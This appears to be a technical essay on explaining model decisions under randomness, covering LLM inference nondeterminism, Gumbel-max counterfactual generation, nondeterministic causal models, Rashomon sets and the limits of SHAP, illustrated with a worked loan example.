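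Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran the same texts alone and in batches of 32 and compared the top-scoring token at 32,640 steps. The token changed at 62 steps (0.19%), and at each of these the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the texts alone a second time, nothing changed. Even rare changes matter because one different token alters the input to every later step. On 256 maths word problems, a fine-tuned version of the model wrote a different answer in the batch than alone 53.8% of the time.

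The number format matters much more than the batch size. In another test with 32,640 steps, the coarse 16-bit format bfloat16 led to 320 changes, the finer 16-bit format float16 to 45, and 32-bit numbers to none. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave the same statistics. With texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect on one version of the model, but with 256 tokens it altered the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty conclude that the error comes from a small set of arithmetic paths and is not random noise. How often each path occurs depends on the server's traffic.

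The differences also affect sampled outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probability of the top token typically shifted between runs by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points with bfloat16 and by less than 0.1 with float16. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that small shifts like these can change which token the sampler draws when the temperature is above zero, so a saved seed may not be enough to reproduce an answer.

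Providers can remove most of this variation by using more computation. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 32-bit arithmetic, or operations whose results don't depend on batch size, would require roughly twice as much. They also trained the model to widen the gap between its top two scores, which reduced the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. Without such measures, a complete explanation of one user's answer might have to include how many other people were using the service.

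### A loan decision with a random draw

Suppose the lender deliberately randomizes its decisions, for example to find out whether people it would normally refuse would repay their loans. Applicants are qualified if they meet the old rule: (adequate income AND low debt) OR guarantor. The lender now approves qualified applicants with probability 0.9 and all others with probability 0.2. The applicant with adequate income, low debt and a guarantor gets the loan and asks why.

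No set of attributes is a sufficient reason, because the lender refuses the same application one time in ten even when all three attributes are fixed. A refusal is possible without changing any attribute, so the empty set is a contrastive reason, and the only minimal one. This agrees with the hitting-set relation, since no set can share an attribute with the empty set. All three attributes therefore count as irrelevant, even though a guarantor raises some applicants' chances of approval from 20% to 90%.

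SHAP scores can still be computed, because they only need an average output for each set of attributes. The probability of approval is 0.9 for qualified applicants and 0.2 for everyone else, a difference of 0.7, so each score is 0.7 times what it was under the old rule. But two identical applicants get the same scores even if the lender approves one and refuses the other. The scores explain the probability of approval, and no attribute accounts for the difference between that probability and the actual decision.

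### Explaining the probability

One fix is to explain the probability of the decision instead of the decision itself, since the probability is a function of the attributes. The minimal sufficient reasons for "the probability of approval is 0.9" are {guarantor} and {income, debt}, as under the old rule. The same sets explain why approval is the most likely output. But if the lender approved unqualified applicants with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, approval would be the most likely output for everyone. The empty set would then be a sufficient reason for approval being the most likely output, and the explanation would omit that qualifying raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points.

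Even a language model's most likely output can be very improbable. If a model writes 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact text is about 1 in 38,000. It makes more sense to explain the probability that the text has some property, such as recommending approval, than that of the exact text.

Another repair keeps the decision but weakens the guarantee. A set S then counts as sufficient for approval if

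for all x: if xᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S, then P(the model approves x) ≥ δ.

The probability here is taken over the model's own noise, and the condition must hold for every combination of the free attributes. The δ-sufficient reasons in a later section take the probability over the unknown attributes instead. When δ is above 0.2 and at most 0.9, the minimal reasons are again {guarantor} and {income, debt}. When δ is 0.2 or below, the empty set is sufficient, and when δ is 0.95, no set is sufficient.

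This weaker guarantee is an ordinary guarantee about a function that returns "yes" when the probability of approval is at least δ. The hitting-set relation therefore still holds, and the deletion procedure still works if a program can compute or bound the probabilities. A program can do neither when the non-determinism is not stochastic, and Cooper and colleagues warn that probabilistic conclusions may be unsound in that case.

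Neither repair can explain an unlucky decision. Suppose a lender refuses qualified applicants with probability 0.1 and unqualified ones with probability 0.8, and a qualified applicant is refused. If δ is above 0.1, not even the full set of attributes is sufficient for the refusal. If δ is 0.1 or less, the empty set is sufficient, because every applicant has at least a 0.1 probability of refusal. No attribute therefore appears in a minimal reason at any value of δ. That may be the right answer, since the applicant was unlucky, but it leaves open whether a different application would have succeeded on that occasion.

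### Recording the draw

To answer that question, the lender could record the random draw and treat it as one more input. The draw, u, is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The decision is then a function of four inputs, and the original definitions apply. But there are many ways to turn u into a decision, and the probabilities do not determine which one the lender uses. The table compares two of them for the applicant with all three attributes when u is 0.1.

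| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants get the loan if | u ≤ 0.9 | u ≤ 0.9 |
| Other applicants get the loan if | u ≤ 0.2 | u > 0.8 |
| Minimal sufficient reasons | {u} | {u, guarantor} and {u, income, debt} |
| Minimal contrastive reasons | {u} | {u}, {income, guarantor} and {debt, guarantor} |

Rule A approves every applicant with a draw of 0.1, so the draw alone explains the decision. Rule B rejects an unqualified applicant with the same draw, so the attributes matter too. Both rules approve 90% of qualified applicants and 20% of the others, so no amount of data on who gets loans could distinguish them.

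The rules also give different answers when nobody has recorded u. If a qualified applicant got the loan, u was between 0 and 0.9. Under rule A, they would also have got it if unqualified, provided u was at most 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2/0.9, or 22%. Under rule B, u would have to be between 0.8 and 0.9, which has a probability of 11%. These are the extremes for this lender, and other rules with the same approval rates give values in between. If the lender refused an unqualified applicant, the probability that they would have got the loan if qualified is 87.5% under rule A and 100% under rule B.

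With other approval rates, the probabilities alone may leave completely open what a different input would have produced. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) shows this with an example that has one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no output. Suppose that input 1 leads to "yes" 30% of the time and input 0 leads to "yes" 40% of the time. After a "yes" on input 1, one hidden rule consistent with these rates implies that input 0 would certainly have given "no", and another implies that it would certainly have given "yes".

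Someone with access to the lender's code could look up the rule, but it might reflect an arbitrary programming choice. A common method lists the possible outcomes in a fixed order, gives each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability, and picks the outcome whose stretch contains u. Suppose a lender lists "large loan, small loan, refusal", with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. At u = 0.32 the applicant gets the small loan. With a better credit record the probabilities would have been 33%, 50% and 17%, and the same draw would have given the large loan. If the programmer had listed the small loan first, the applicant would have got it in both cases.

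### How Gumbel-max sampling fixes the rule

Two teams proposed a more principled rule for language models in 2024. Both used Gumbel-max sampling, which gives each token t its own random number gₜ and picks the token with the highest value of

log pₜ + gₜ,

where pₜ is the token's probability. The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, under which gₜ is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). With this choice of noise, the method picks each token with exactly the probability pₜ, so the outputs look the same as those of any other correct sampler. To find out what the model would have written after a different prompt, a program recalculates the probabilities and reuses the old noise.

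*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule because it has counterfactual stability, which roughly means that the chosen token changes only if another token has become more likely relative to it. In the paper's example, the model picks token A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, and it would still have picked A if the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3.

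If token t was chosen, then log pₜ + gₜ was at least as high as log pₛ + gₛ for any other token s. Suppose a new prompt multiplies the probability of t by at least as large a factor as that of s. Then log pₜ gains at least as much as log pₛ, while the noise terms gₜ and gₛ stay the same, so s cannot score higher than t.

For a yes-or-no decision, Gumbel-max sampling is equivalent to rule A. The lender approves if log p + g₁ is greater than log(1 − p) + g₀, that is, if g₀ − g₁ is less than log(p/(1 − p)). That limit rises with p, so any noise that gets an unqualified applicant approved would also get a qualified one approved. Rule B violates stability because, with a draw of 0.95, it approves an unqualified applicant but would have rejected the same person if they had found a guarantor.

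Stability makes the answers more sensible, but with more than two outcomes, Gumbel-max is not the only stable sampler, and Chatzi and colleagues suggest testing others. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, in which people add random noise to the value of each option and choose the one with the highest total. They prove that the noise in this model must follow the Gumbel distribution for the choices to match a language model's probabilities. They acknowledge that their case for using Thurstone's model rests mostly on precedent.

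### What the experiments found

Chatzi and colleagues built the method into two open models, Llama 3 and Ministral, with about 8 billion parameters each. Their program saves the random number generator's state at every step, which takes little memory, and later regenerates the noise from the saved states. Saving only the initial seed would not be enough, because an edited text may have a different number of tokens, in which case the noise would no longer line up with the right steps.

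In one demonstration, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve and let the model continue with the same noise. The next passage was identical, but Captain Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. The name changed the ending, though it should not matter to the plot. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words, and nobody could have told whether the name or the noise was responsible.

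In a larger test, the team took answers to 2,000 questions people had asked chatbots, replaced one token in each answer, and had the models rewrite the rest. Rewrites that reused the original noise were consistently closer to the original answers than rewrites with fresh noise. The proof of stability does not cover common samplers that consider only the most likely tokens, but the result held for them too.

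The researchers also used the method to look for bias. They had Llama generate 114 fictional people with an age, sex, occupation, income and other census attributes, then changed each person's sex while keeping the Gumbel noise the same. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women. The fictional men and women had equal median incomes, so comparing medians would have missed the effect. The sample is small, and the size of the effect for any one person depends on the choice of Gumbel noise.

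Ravfogel and colleagues developed an algorithm for when nobody saved the noise, which infers noise values that could have produced a given text. For each token in the text, it first draws a winning total of score plus noise, then draws lower totals for all the other tokens the model could have chosen. This is like inferring that u was between 0 and 0.9 because a qualified applicant got the loan. Each run gives one possible set of noise values, so the answer is a distribution over texts.

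They used it to find out what a text would have looked like if someone had altered the model before it wrote the text. One alteration edited a single fact in GPT2-XL, moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Others made a model more truthful or trained it to follow instructions. The researchers gave the original models the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences, then rewrote each of 500 continuations using the altered model and the inferred noise. An alteration without side effects should have left almost all of these texts unchanged. The edits to single facts were the most precise, but the texts still changed by 10–15%, measured by the number of single changes needed to turn the original text into the rewritten one. For 75 sentences that did mention the Louvre and Paris, 54.6% of the rewritten texts placed the museum in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. Other details also changed.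 In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, aims to use recovered noise to show students a better version of their own essay instead of an example essay by someone else. The system infers the noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text. It then has the model generate a version with a different score on one criterion, reusing the noise multiplied by a factor β that controls how close the result stays to the original.

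They tested it on 4,689 summaries by school pupils and 2,279 essays by university students learning English. On the essays, it beat three other methods at staying close to the original and reaching the requested score. On the summaries, one of those methods stayed closer to the original (0.50 against 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1) but hardly ever reached the requested score (its agreement with the target was 0.10, against 0.67 for the new system). These results show that the noise is useful for controlling similarity. They do not support any claim about what the student would have written, because the student's text was not produced by a Gumbel sampler.

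### Running the model again

Beckers objects to the Gumbel method on more general grounds. The method replaces the sampler that a language model uses with a different one and assumes that this leaves the model unchanged. The replacement preserves the model's probabilities, but not what it would have written in a particular case. The Gumbel method matches neither a literal nor an idealised description of the sampler. A literal description would include the actual random number generator, its seed and the order in which the program lists the tokens. An idealised description would treat each token as a genuinely random draw, with no hidden number behind it.

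Beckers prefers the idealised description, which leads to a much simpler procedure. We can find out what a model might have written after another prompt by running it on that prompt. The first answer gives no information about the second, so the counterfactual probabilities are the same as the ordinary ones. In the loan example, an approved applicant would have had a 20% chance of approval if they had not qualified, and a refused applicant would have had a 90% chance if they had qualified, regardless of the first decision. The procedure requires no access to the sampler, so it works with commercial models whose code is secret.

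Beckers also argues that stability is the wrong property for explanation. A contrastive explanation identifies a small change to the input that changes the output a lot. A stable sampler makes good explanations needlessly hard to find because it keeps the output as close as possible to the original. Stability is useful, however, for someone who wants to edit a few words of a text and keep the rest.

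In the story about the two captains, reusing the noise separated the effect of the name from the effect of luck in a single comparison. An auditor who instead runs the model again with fresh random draws would have to generate many stories for each name and compare the two collections. This is practical for yes-or-no answers and multiple-choice questions, but much harder for long texts, where almost every output is unique.

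### Causal models with several possible outcomes

The idealised description rests on a general theory from *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024). In an ordinary structural causal model, an equation determines each variable's value from its causes and some outside noise. Once the noise is known, every question about what would have happened has exactly one answer. Beckers's equations can instead return a set of possible values, with no hidden variable that selects one of them.

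In the paper's example, a patient has a disease that is fatal without treatment, while treated patients may or may not recover. With T = 1 for treatment and R = 1 for recovery, the equation is

R ∈ {0, 1} if T = 1, and R = 0 if T = 0.

If a patient receives no treatment and dies, an ordinary causal model must contain a hidden fact about whether treatment would have saved her. Some statisticians, including Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, reject such facts as unscientific, while Judea Pearl and others use them to work out who benefits from a treatment. Beckers attempts a compromise with models that keep the counterfactual questions but don't require a single answer. In such a model, it is true both that the patient might have recovered with treatment and that she might not have. These models require only that no stable set of variables determines the outcome, not that the world itself is random.

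Before answering a question about an actual case, the method replaces the set of possible values with the value that occurred, but only for the causes that were actually present. If a treated patient recovered, then "if she had been treated, she would have recovered" is certain. It is not certain in a similar logic by Barbero, because supposing the treatment reopens the outcome even though she received it. Beckers considers this a serious flaw in Barbero's logic. A version of the method with probabilities likewise gives the actual outcome a probability of 1 under the actual causes and leaves all other probabilities unchanged.

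This solves the problem at the start of the loan example. Once the approved applicant's outcome is fixed, the lender can't refuse unless something changes, so the empty set is not a contrastive reason. The other reasons depend on which variables the causal model contains. Suppose first that the decision depends directly on the three attributes. Any change to them then creates new circumstances with a new draw, in which the lender might have refused. Only the full set of attributes is therefore sufficient, and citing all of them explains nothing.

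If we add a variable for whether the applicant is qualified and let the decision depend only on that, losing the guarantor leaves this applicant qualified, so the approval stands. The minimal sufficient reasons are once again {guarantor} and {income, debt}, and the minimal contrastive reasons are {income, guarantor} and {debt, guarantor}. Beckers's approach therefore removes the need to choose between rules A and B, but it requires choosing how to divide the process into steps. In a language model, every generated token depends directly on the whole prompt, so adding even a comma leads to a new random draw for every token.

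The refined model also explains unlucky decisions poorly. If the lender refuses a qualified applicant, the model treats refusal as certain for as long as the applicant stays qualified. This makes {guarantor} a minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, even though having a guarantor makes refusal much less likely. Rule A with a recorded draw of 0.95 gives a better explanation because it includes only the draw.

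*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) builds a definition of cause on the same foundation, in which an outcome depends on an event if the outcome might have been different without the event. Ordinary causal models require that the outcome would have been different.

### Chance as the environment's reaction

Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, say it is unclear how Beckers's equation-based models could represent the order of events or changes that last until something reverses them. They work instead in the situation calculus, a logical language in which every state of the world is the result of a sequence of actions.

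In their version, each action consists of an agent's choice followed by a reaction from the environment that the agent cannot control. Their example is a robot that moves between locations, some of them risky. When it enters a risky location, the reaction determines whether it becomes vulnerable. Like the draw u, the reaction settles the outcome once it is known. But it belongs to one action, so it does not determine what would have happened if the robot had gone elsewhere.

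An action certainly causes an effect if it is a cause under every possible series of reactions, and possibly causes it if it is a cause under at least one. Suppose a robot enters two risky locations in turn and is vulnerable at the end. If it became vulnerable at the first location, the first move was the direct cause; otherwise, the second was. Someone who knows the moves but not the reactions can conclude only that each move possibly caused the vulnerability. A complete record of the reactions would show which move was the direct cause.

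Checking every series of reactions quickly becomes impractical, since 20 actions with two possible reactions each allow more than a million series. Khan and colleagues therefore extend a technique called regression, which turns a question about the final situation, step by step, into one about the initial situation. For a single loan decision, this method adds little beyond saying that the lender might have refused. It is more useful when an applicant pays off debts, finds a guarantor and applies several times, and the order of these steps matters. But "possibly" can mean anything from a remote chance to near certainty, so an applicant deciding whether to try again would still need the probabilities.

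## Explanations that change when the model is retrained

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. A lender's trained network can still be a fixed function whose decisions have exact sufficient reasons, but another training run would have produced a different function, perhaps with different reasons.

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote about this problem in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect. Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for all models of a given type whose error is within a tolerance ε of the lowest achievable error.

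### Same records, different reasons

Suppose the lender trains a model on past decisions that followed the original rule. In these records, every applicant without a guarantor had both adequate income and low debt, or had neither. Three models then fit the records perfectly.

| The model approves if | Minimal sufficient reasons for approving an applicant with all three attributes | Minimal contrastive reasons for refusing an applicant with none |
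|---|---|---|
| (income AND debt) OR guarantor | {income, debt}, {guarantor} | {income, debt}, {guarantor} |
| income OR guarantor | {income}, {guarantor} | {income}, {guarantor} |
| debt OR guarantor | {debt}, {guarantor} | {debt}, {guarantor} |

The models disagree only about applicants without a guarantor who have exactly one of the other two attributes, and the records contain no such applicants. But a sufficient reason also has to hold for inputs missing from the records, so {income} is sufficient in the second model and not in the others. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the SHAP scores are 1/8 for income and 0 for debt in the second model, and the reverse in the third.

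In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested which sources of randomness in training change explanations most. They trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data, or only in dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They then counted how many of the highest-scoring attributes two accurate networks shared when both predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally led to the least overlap. The differences were smaller on images, but the image networks also had a different architecture, so the cause is unclear.

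Larger Rashomon sets did not always show more disagreement. On the tabular data, changing the data order produced more networks within the tolerance than changing the initial weights did, but those networks agreed with one another more.

### Trees against linear models

The model type can affect explanations even more than the seed does. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and one linear model, logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets with three random seeds. The study kept only the test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, an average of 68.3% of cases. It then compared the models' SHAP scores in pairs, making 93,510 comparisons in total.

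The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two models rank the attributes in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. The average was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the linear one.

Spearman's correlation gives every rank the same weight. Swapping the top two of three attributes lowers it to 0.5, but swapping the top two of 20 leaves it above 0.99. A low value can therefore come mostly from attributes that hardly matter. However, Thackshanaramana also found that 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of the top three attributes. On census data about income, marital status, relationship and occupation consistently ranked highest for the tree-based model XGBoost, while education, sex and age ranked highest for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex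 discrimination would therefore see a warning sign only in the explanation of the logistic regression.

A further experiment included neural networks.

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
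| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Neural networks disagreed with each other almost as often as trees and linear models did, so model type alone cannot explain the disagreement.

To rule out chance in training, Thackshanaramana trained pairs of models on identical data. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of 1.000, while pairs of one XGBoost and one logistic regression model averaged 0.369. Thackshanaramana concludes that training variance explains none of the gap. But at its default settings, XGBoost uses every row and every attribute for each tree, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. The experiment does show that model type matters when the data are the same.

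The paper also includes a theorem about interactions, where the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. If the true relationship contains an interaction, trees will agree with each other more than with linear models, however much data there is. In a linear model with independent attributes, an attribute's SHAP score does not depend on the values of the others. A tree can learn the interaction, so its score for income can depend on debt, which changes the order of the scores for some inputs. But two trees should approach the same function, and therefore the same scores, as the data grow.

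Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theorem does not specify how large the gap is for an interaction of a given strength, or explain why neural networks disagree with one another. The experiments mostly cover SHAP scores for yes-or-no predictions on tabular data. With LIME, another attribution method, the gap between the agreement of two tree models and the agreement of a tree model with a linear one was only 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP.

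The theorem also wrongly rules out a gap when there are no interactions, since a curved relationship is enough to create one. If the true relationship is x₁² + x₂, with independent attributes and x₁ symmetric around zero, the best linear model gives x₁ a weight of zero, while a tree can give it a large score. The proof has a more serious problem. By the reasoning in its step about trees, two models with the same predictions on almost all inputs must have almost the same scores. That reasoning would apply equally to a tree and a linear model, which would leave no gap. The experimental results do not depend on this step, because the models agreed on only some of the inputs.

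### Why one ranking cannot fit every model

Attributes are collinear if they are strongly correlated, as income and debt might be. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear attributes can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful if it puts one attribute above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
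- It is complete if it puts every pair of attributes in order, without ties.

The proof is four lines long. Suppose one model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income. A complete ranking has to put one attribute first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

The proof relies entirely on the assumption that two such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. It does not use the correlation, and their definition of the property does not require the models to be accurate. The theorem therefore amounts to the observation that one list cannot match two different lists. The substantial claim is that training on collinear data produces such models.

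Their main argument for this uses symmetry. If two attributes are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. To show that random training reaches both models, they also need exact ties between scores to be vanishingly rare, which they admit they argue only informally.

The swap does not depend on correlation either, but correlation determines how different equally accurate models can be. Suppose the outcome is (1 + Δ/2)x₁ + (1 − Δ/2)x₂ plus noise, where both attributes have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. A linear model that reverses the order of the two weights adds a squared error of more than

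Δ²(1 − ρ)/2.

With a tolerance of 0.01, some acceptable model can reverse a difference Δ of up to 0.14 if the attributes are uncorrelated, 0.45 if their correlation ρ is 0.9, and 1.41 if ρ is 0.99.

Caraker and colleagues' simulations show a similar pattern. When two attributes had equal effects, their order flipped between retrained models about half the time at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.99. When the effects differed by 0.2, the order never flipped at a correlation of 0.7 but still flipped 50% of the time at 0.95. For the same difference at a correlation of 0.9, the paper reports a flip rate of 48% in one table and 0% in another, so the exact thresholds are doubtful.

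They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. One cause is that gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses income, less is left for debt to explain. Their theory predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, the model should use the first attribute 5.26 times as often as the other. The measured ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three, so the theory overstates the effect.

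### Averages and ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages SHAP scores over independently trained models and reports a tie if the averages do not clearly differ. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, finds that simply averaging over different seeds removes most of the problem in linear settings. This helps only if changing the seed changes the trained model. Caraker and colleagues' sample code trains 25 XGBoost models that differ only in the seed, which at default settings would probably produce 25 identical models.

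The number of models needed depends on how close the scores are. If the average scores of two attributes differ by d, with a standard deviation of σ across models, about 2.71σ²/d² models are enough to get the order right 95% of the time. In simulations, averaging scores over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. But for two closely related tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset, the flip rate with 25 models was still 29.8%. A reported tie may mean that two attributes matter equally, or only that there were too few models to separate them.

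Averaging explanations across retrained models shows what the training procedure's models tend to rely on. This helps in studying the data or the procedure, but it does not explain the decision of the model in use. Averaging the explanations of the second and third loan models gives income and debt 1/16 each and the guarantor 1/8. These values are correct for a model that outputs the average of the two, but not for either original model.

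Caraker and colleagues suggest that if explanations of a lender's models alternate between income and the debt-to-income ratio, the lender should name both as joint reasons for a refusal. That notice would stay the same after retraining. But if the lender uses the second loan model, an applicant who pays off debt because of the notice gains nothing. For questions about one particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning that the scores are unstable.

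Thackshanaramana proposes deciding when such a warning is necessary by averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same case. A fifth model's explanation agreed 89.2% of the time when the average over four models was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same datasets they were tested on, so they may work less well on other data.

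### Claims that hold for every good model

Averaging feature scores across models can also hide a model that ranks the features differently. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on artificial data in which x₁ and x₂ played symmetrical roles. For the input they examined, the average SHAP scores were 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, a difference with no basis in the data. Four networks ranked x₂ higher, but the other ranked x₁ higher and had the second-lowest error of the five.

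Laberge and colleagues keep only the statements on which all good models agree. In this case, x₁ and x₂ both rank above x₃, but neither ranks above the other. A fourth attribute, which had no effect on the outcome, drops out because the networks disagree about the sign of its score. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. They prove that averaging the scores of good models never contradicts such an order, so their method only removes claims. A higher tolerance admits more models and leaves fewer claims, eventually none.

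The same idea works for guarantees. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a sufficient reason for a single decision function. For a set R of models that all make the same decision on the input a, the condition becomes

for all f in R and all x: if xᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = f(a).

For the three loan models, the minimal sets are {guarantor} and {income, debt}. Either set would have secured approval whichever of these models the lender had trained. Reasons that must hold for more models can be longer. If the tolerance also admits a model that approves only people with a guarantor, and another that ignores guarantors and requires both other attributes, only the full set of three is sufficient. If one good model rejects the applicant, no reason for approval holds for all of them. Apicella and colleagues found such disagreement on the image dataset CIFAR-10, where at least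 two accurate networks predicted different classes for up to about half of the test images.

Advice on how to reverse a decision has the same problem. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that changes that reverse one model's decision often fail to reverse another's. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) surveys methods for finding changes that work across a set of models. In the loan example, an applicant with none of the three attributes could get approval from all three models by finding a guarantor, but a higher income alone would be enough only for the second.

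Some lenders might combine several models by majority vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies how hard such combined models are to explain. A combined model has its own sufficient reasons, which need not hold for each member. If two copies of the second loan model vote with one copy of the third, {income} guarantees approval by the combined model but not by the third model.

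To check a claim against every good model, a program needs a description of the whole Rashomon set. Laberge and colleagues' method can do this efficiently for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, note that computing the set takes immense amounts of memory and time even for small decision trees. Their algorithm approximates the set with far less of both and regularly finds almost all of the trees, but a single missing tree could make a guarantee false. For neural networks, a hundred training runs provide only a sample of the set. Someone also has to choose which types of model to include, because a reason that holds for every good tree may fail for an equally accurate linear model. Thackshanaramana's results suggest that such disagreement between model types is common.

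## Attributes that act jointly inside the model

Trees and linear models disagree partly because trees can learn interactions between attributes. Interactions are a problem even when there is only one model to explain, because a single score per attribute averages over cases where the attribute determines the outcome and cases where it makes no difference.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose all eight combinations of attributes in the loan example are equally likely. For the applicant with adequate income, low debt and a guarantor, the model's average output depends on which attributes are fixed at their actual values, as follows:

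| Fixed attributes | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| income | 3/4 |
| debt | 3/4 |
| guarantor | 1 |
| any two, or all three | 1 |

Income raises the average by 1/8 when it comes first, which happens in a third of all orders. It raises the average by 1/4 when it comes after debt and before the guarantor, which happens in a sixth of them. It adds nothing when it comes after the guarantor. Its SHAP score is therefore 1/3 × 1/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/12. Debt also scores 1/12, and the guarantor scores 5/24.

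Now take a second model that simply adds up points, where each attribute counts as 1 if it is favourable and 0 otherwise:

1/4 + income/6 + debt/6 + 5 · guarantor/12.

This model also outputs 1 for the applicant, and its average output is also 5/8. Each attribute is 1/2 above its mean, so its score is half its weight. The scores are again 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24.

Without the guarantor, the loan model still outputs 1, while the additive model outputs 7/12. The models also have different sufficient reasons, because in the additive model only all three attributes together guarantee an output of 1. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which model produced them, and so cannot tell whether the applicant needed the guarantor.

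The difference depends on which output the scores explain. If a lender approved everyone for whom the additive model gives at least 1/2, its decisions would match the loan model's in all eight cases. A threshold creates interactions between attributes even when the model only adds up their points.

### Scores for irrelevant attributes

An applicant with adequate income, high debt and a guarantor is approved. The only minimal sufficient reason for this approval is {guarantor}, so income is irrelevant. Income still has a SHAP score of 1/24, because knowing that it is adequate raises the average output from 5/8 to 3/4 when nothing else is known. Debt scores −1/12 and the guarantor 5/12.

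A regression tree in the 2024 survey by Marques-Silva shows a sharper conflict. The tree outputs a number from three attributes, x₁, x₂ and x₃:

- If x₁ = 1, the output is 1/2.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₃ is 0 or 2, the output is 0.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 9/2 when x₂ = 0 and 9/4 when x₂ = 1.

The input is (1, 1, 2), so the output is 1/2. Fixing x₁ guarantees this output, and nothing else does, so only x₁ is relevant. With all inputs equally likely, x₁ has a SHAP score of 0, x₂ scores −0.0625 and x₃ scores −0.25. (The survey treats outputs that differ by at most 1/2 as the same, which would make {x₃} sufficient too. The example works as intended with any smaller tolerance.)

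The zero comes from increases and decreases in the average that cancel. Fixing x₁ first lowers the average from 13/16 to 1/2, because outputs of 9/2 and 9/4 are no longer possible. Fixing x₁ after x₃ has been fixed at 2 raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. After weighting, the decreases and increases each total 1/8.

Such examples are the basis of a long-running criticism of SHAP. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that irrelevant attributes can have nonzero scores while relevant ones score zero, even in the same decision. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gave a decision tree in which an irrelevant attribute has the largest absolute score. Létoffé and colleagues (2026) still treat Shapley values as a prime example of explanations that provably lack rigour.

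SHAP measures changes in expected output, while relevance concerns guarantees. The expected output is 13/16 when nothing is known about the input, and it falls to 1/4 once x₃ = 2 is known. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the possibility that SHAP scores and relevance are unrelated measures of importance, but argues that scores with so little connection to relevance would still mislead decision makers, whatever meaning someone gave them.

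Much of this dispute is about what "influence" means. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) cites earlier literature claiming that any attribute without influence on the prediction gets a score of 0. This is true of SHAP if "without influence" means that changing the attribute never changes the output, whatever the other values are. In this sense x₂ does have influence, since changing it can switch the output between 9/2 and 9/4 when x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1. The critics mean influence on the particular prediction, and for the input (1, 1, 2), changing x₂ has no effect unless the other two attributes also change. Both readings are reasonable, but most people who see a bar chart of scores for their own loan application will probably assume the critics' reading. The score of 0 for x₁ is harder to defend on either reading, because changing x₁ alone would change the output from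 1/2 to 0.

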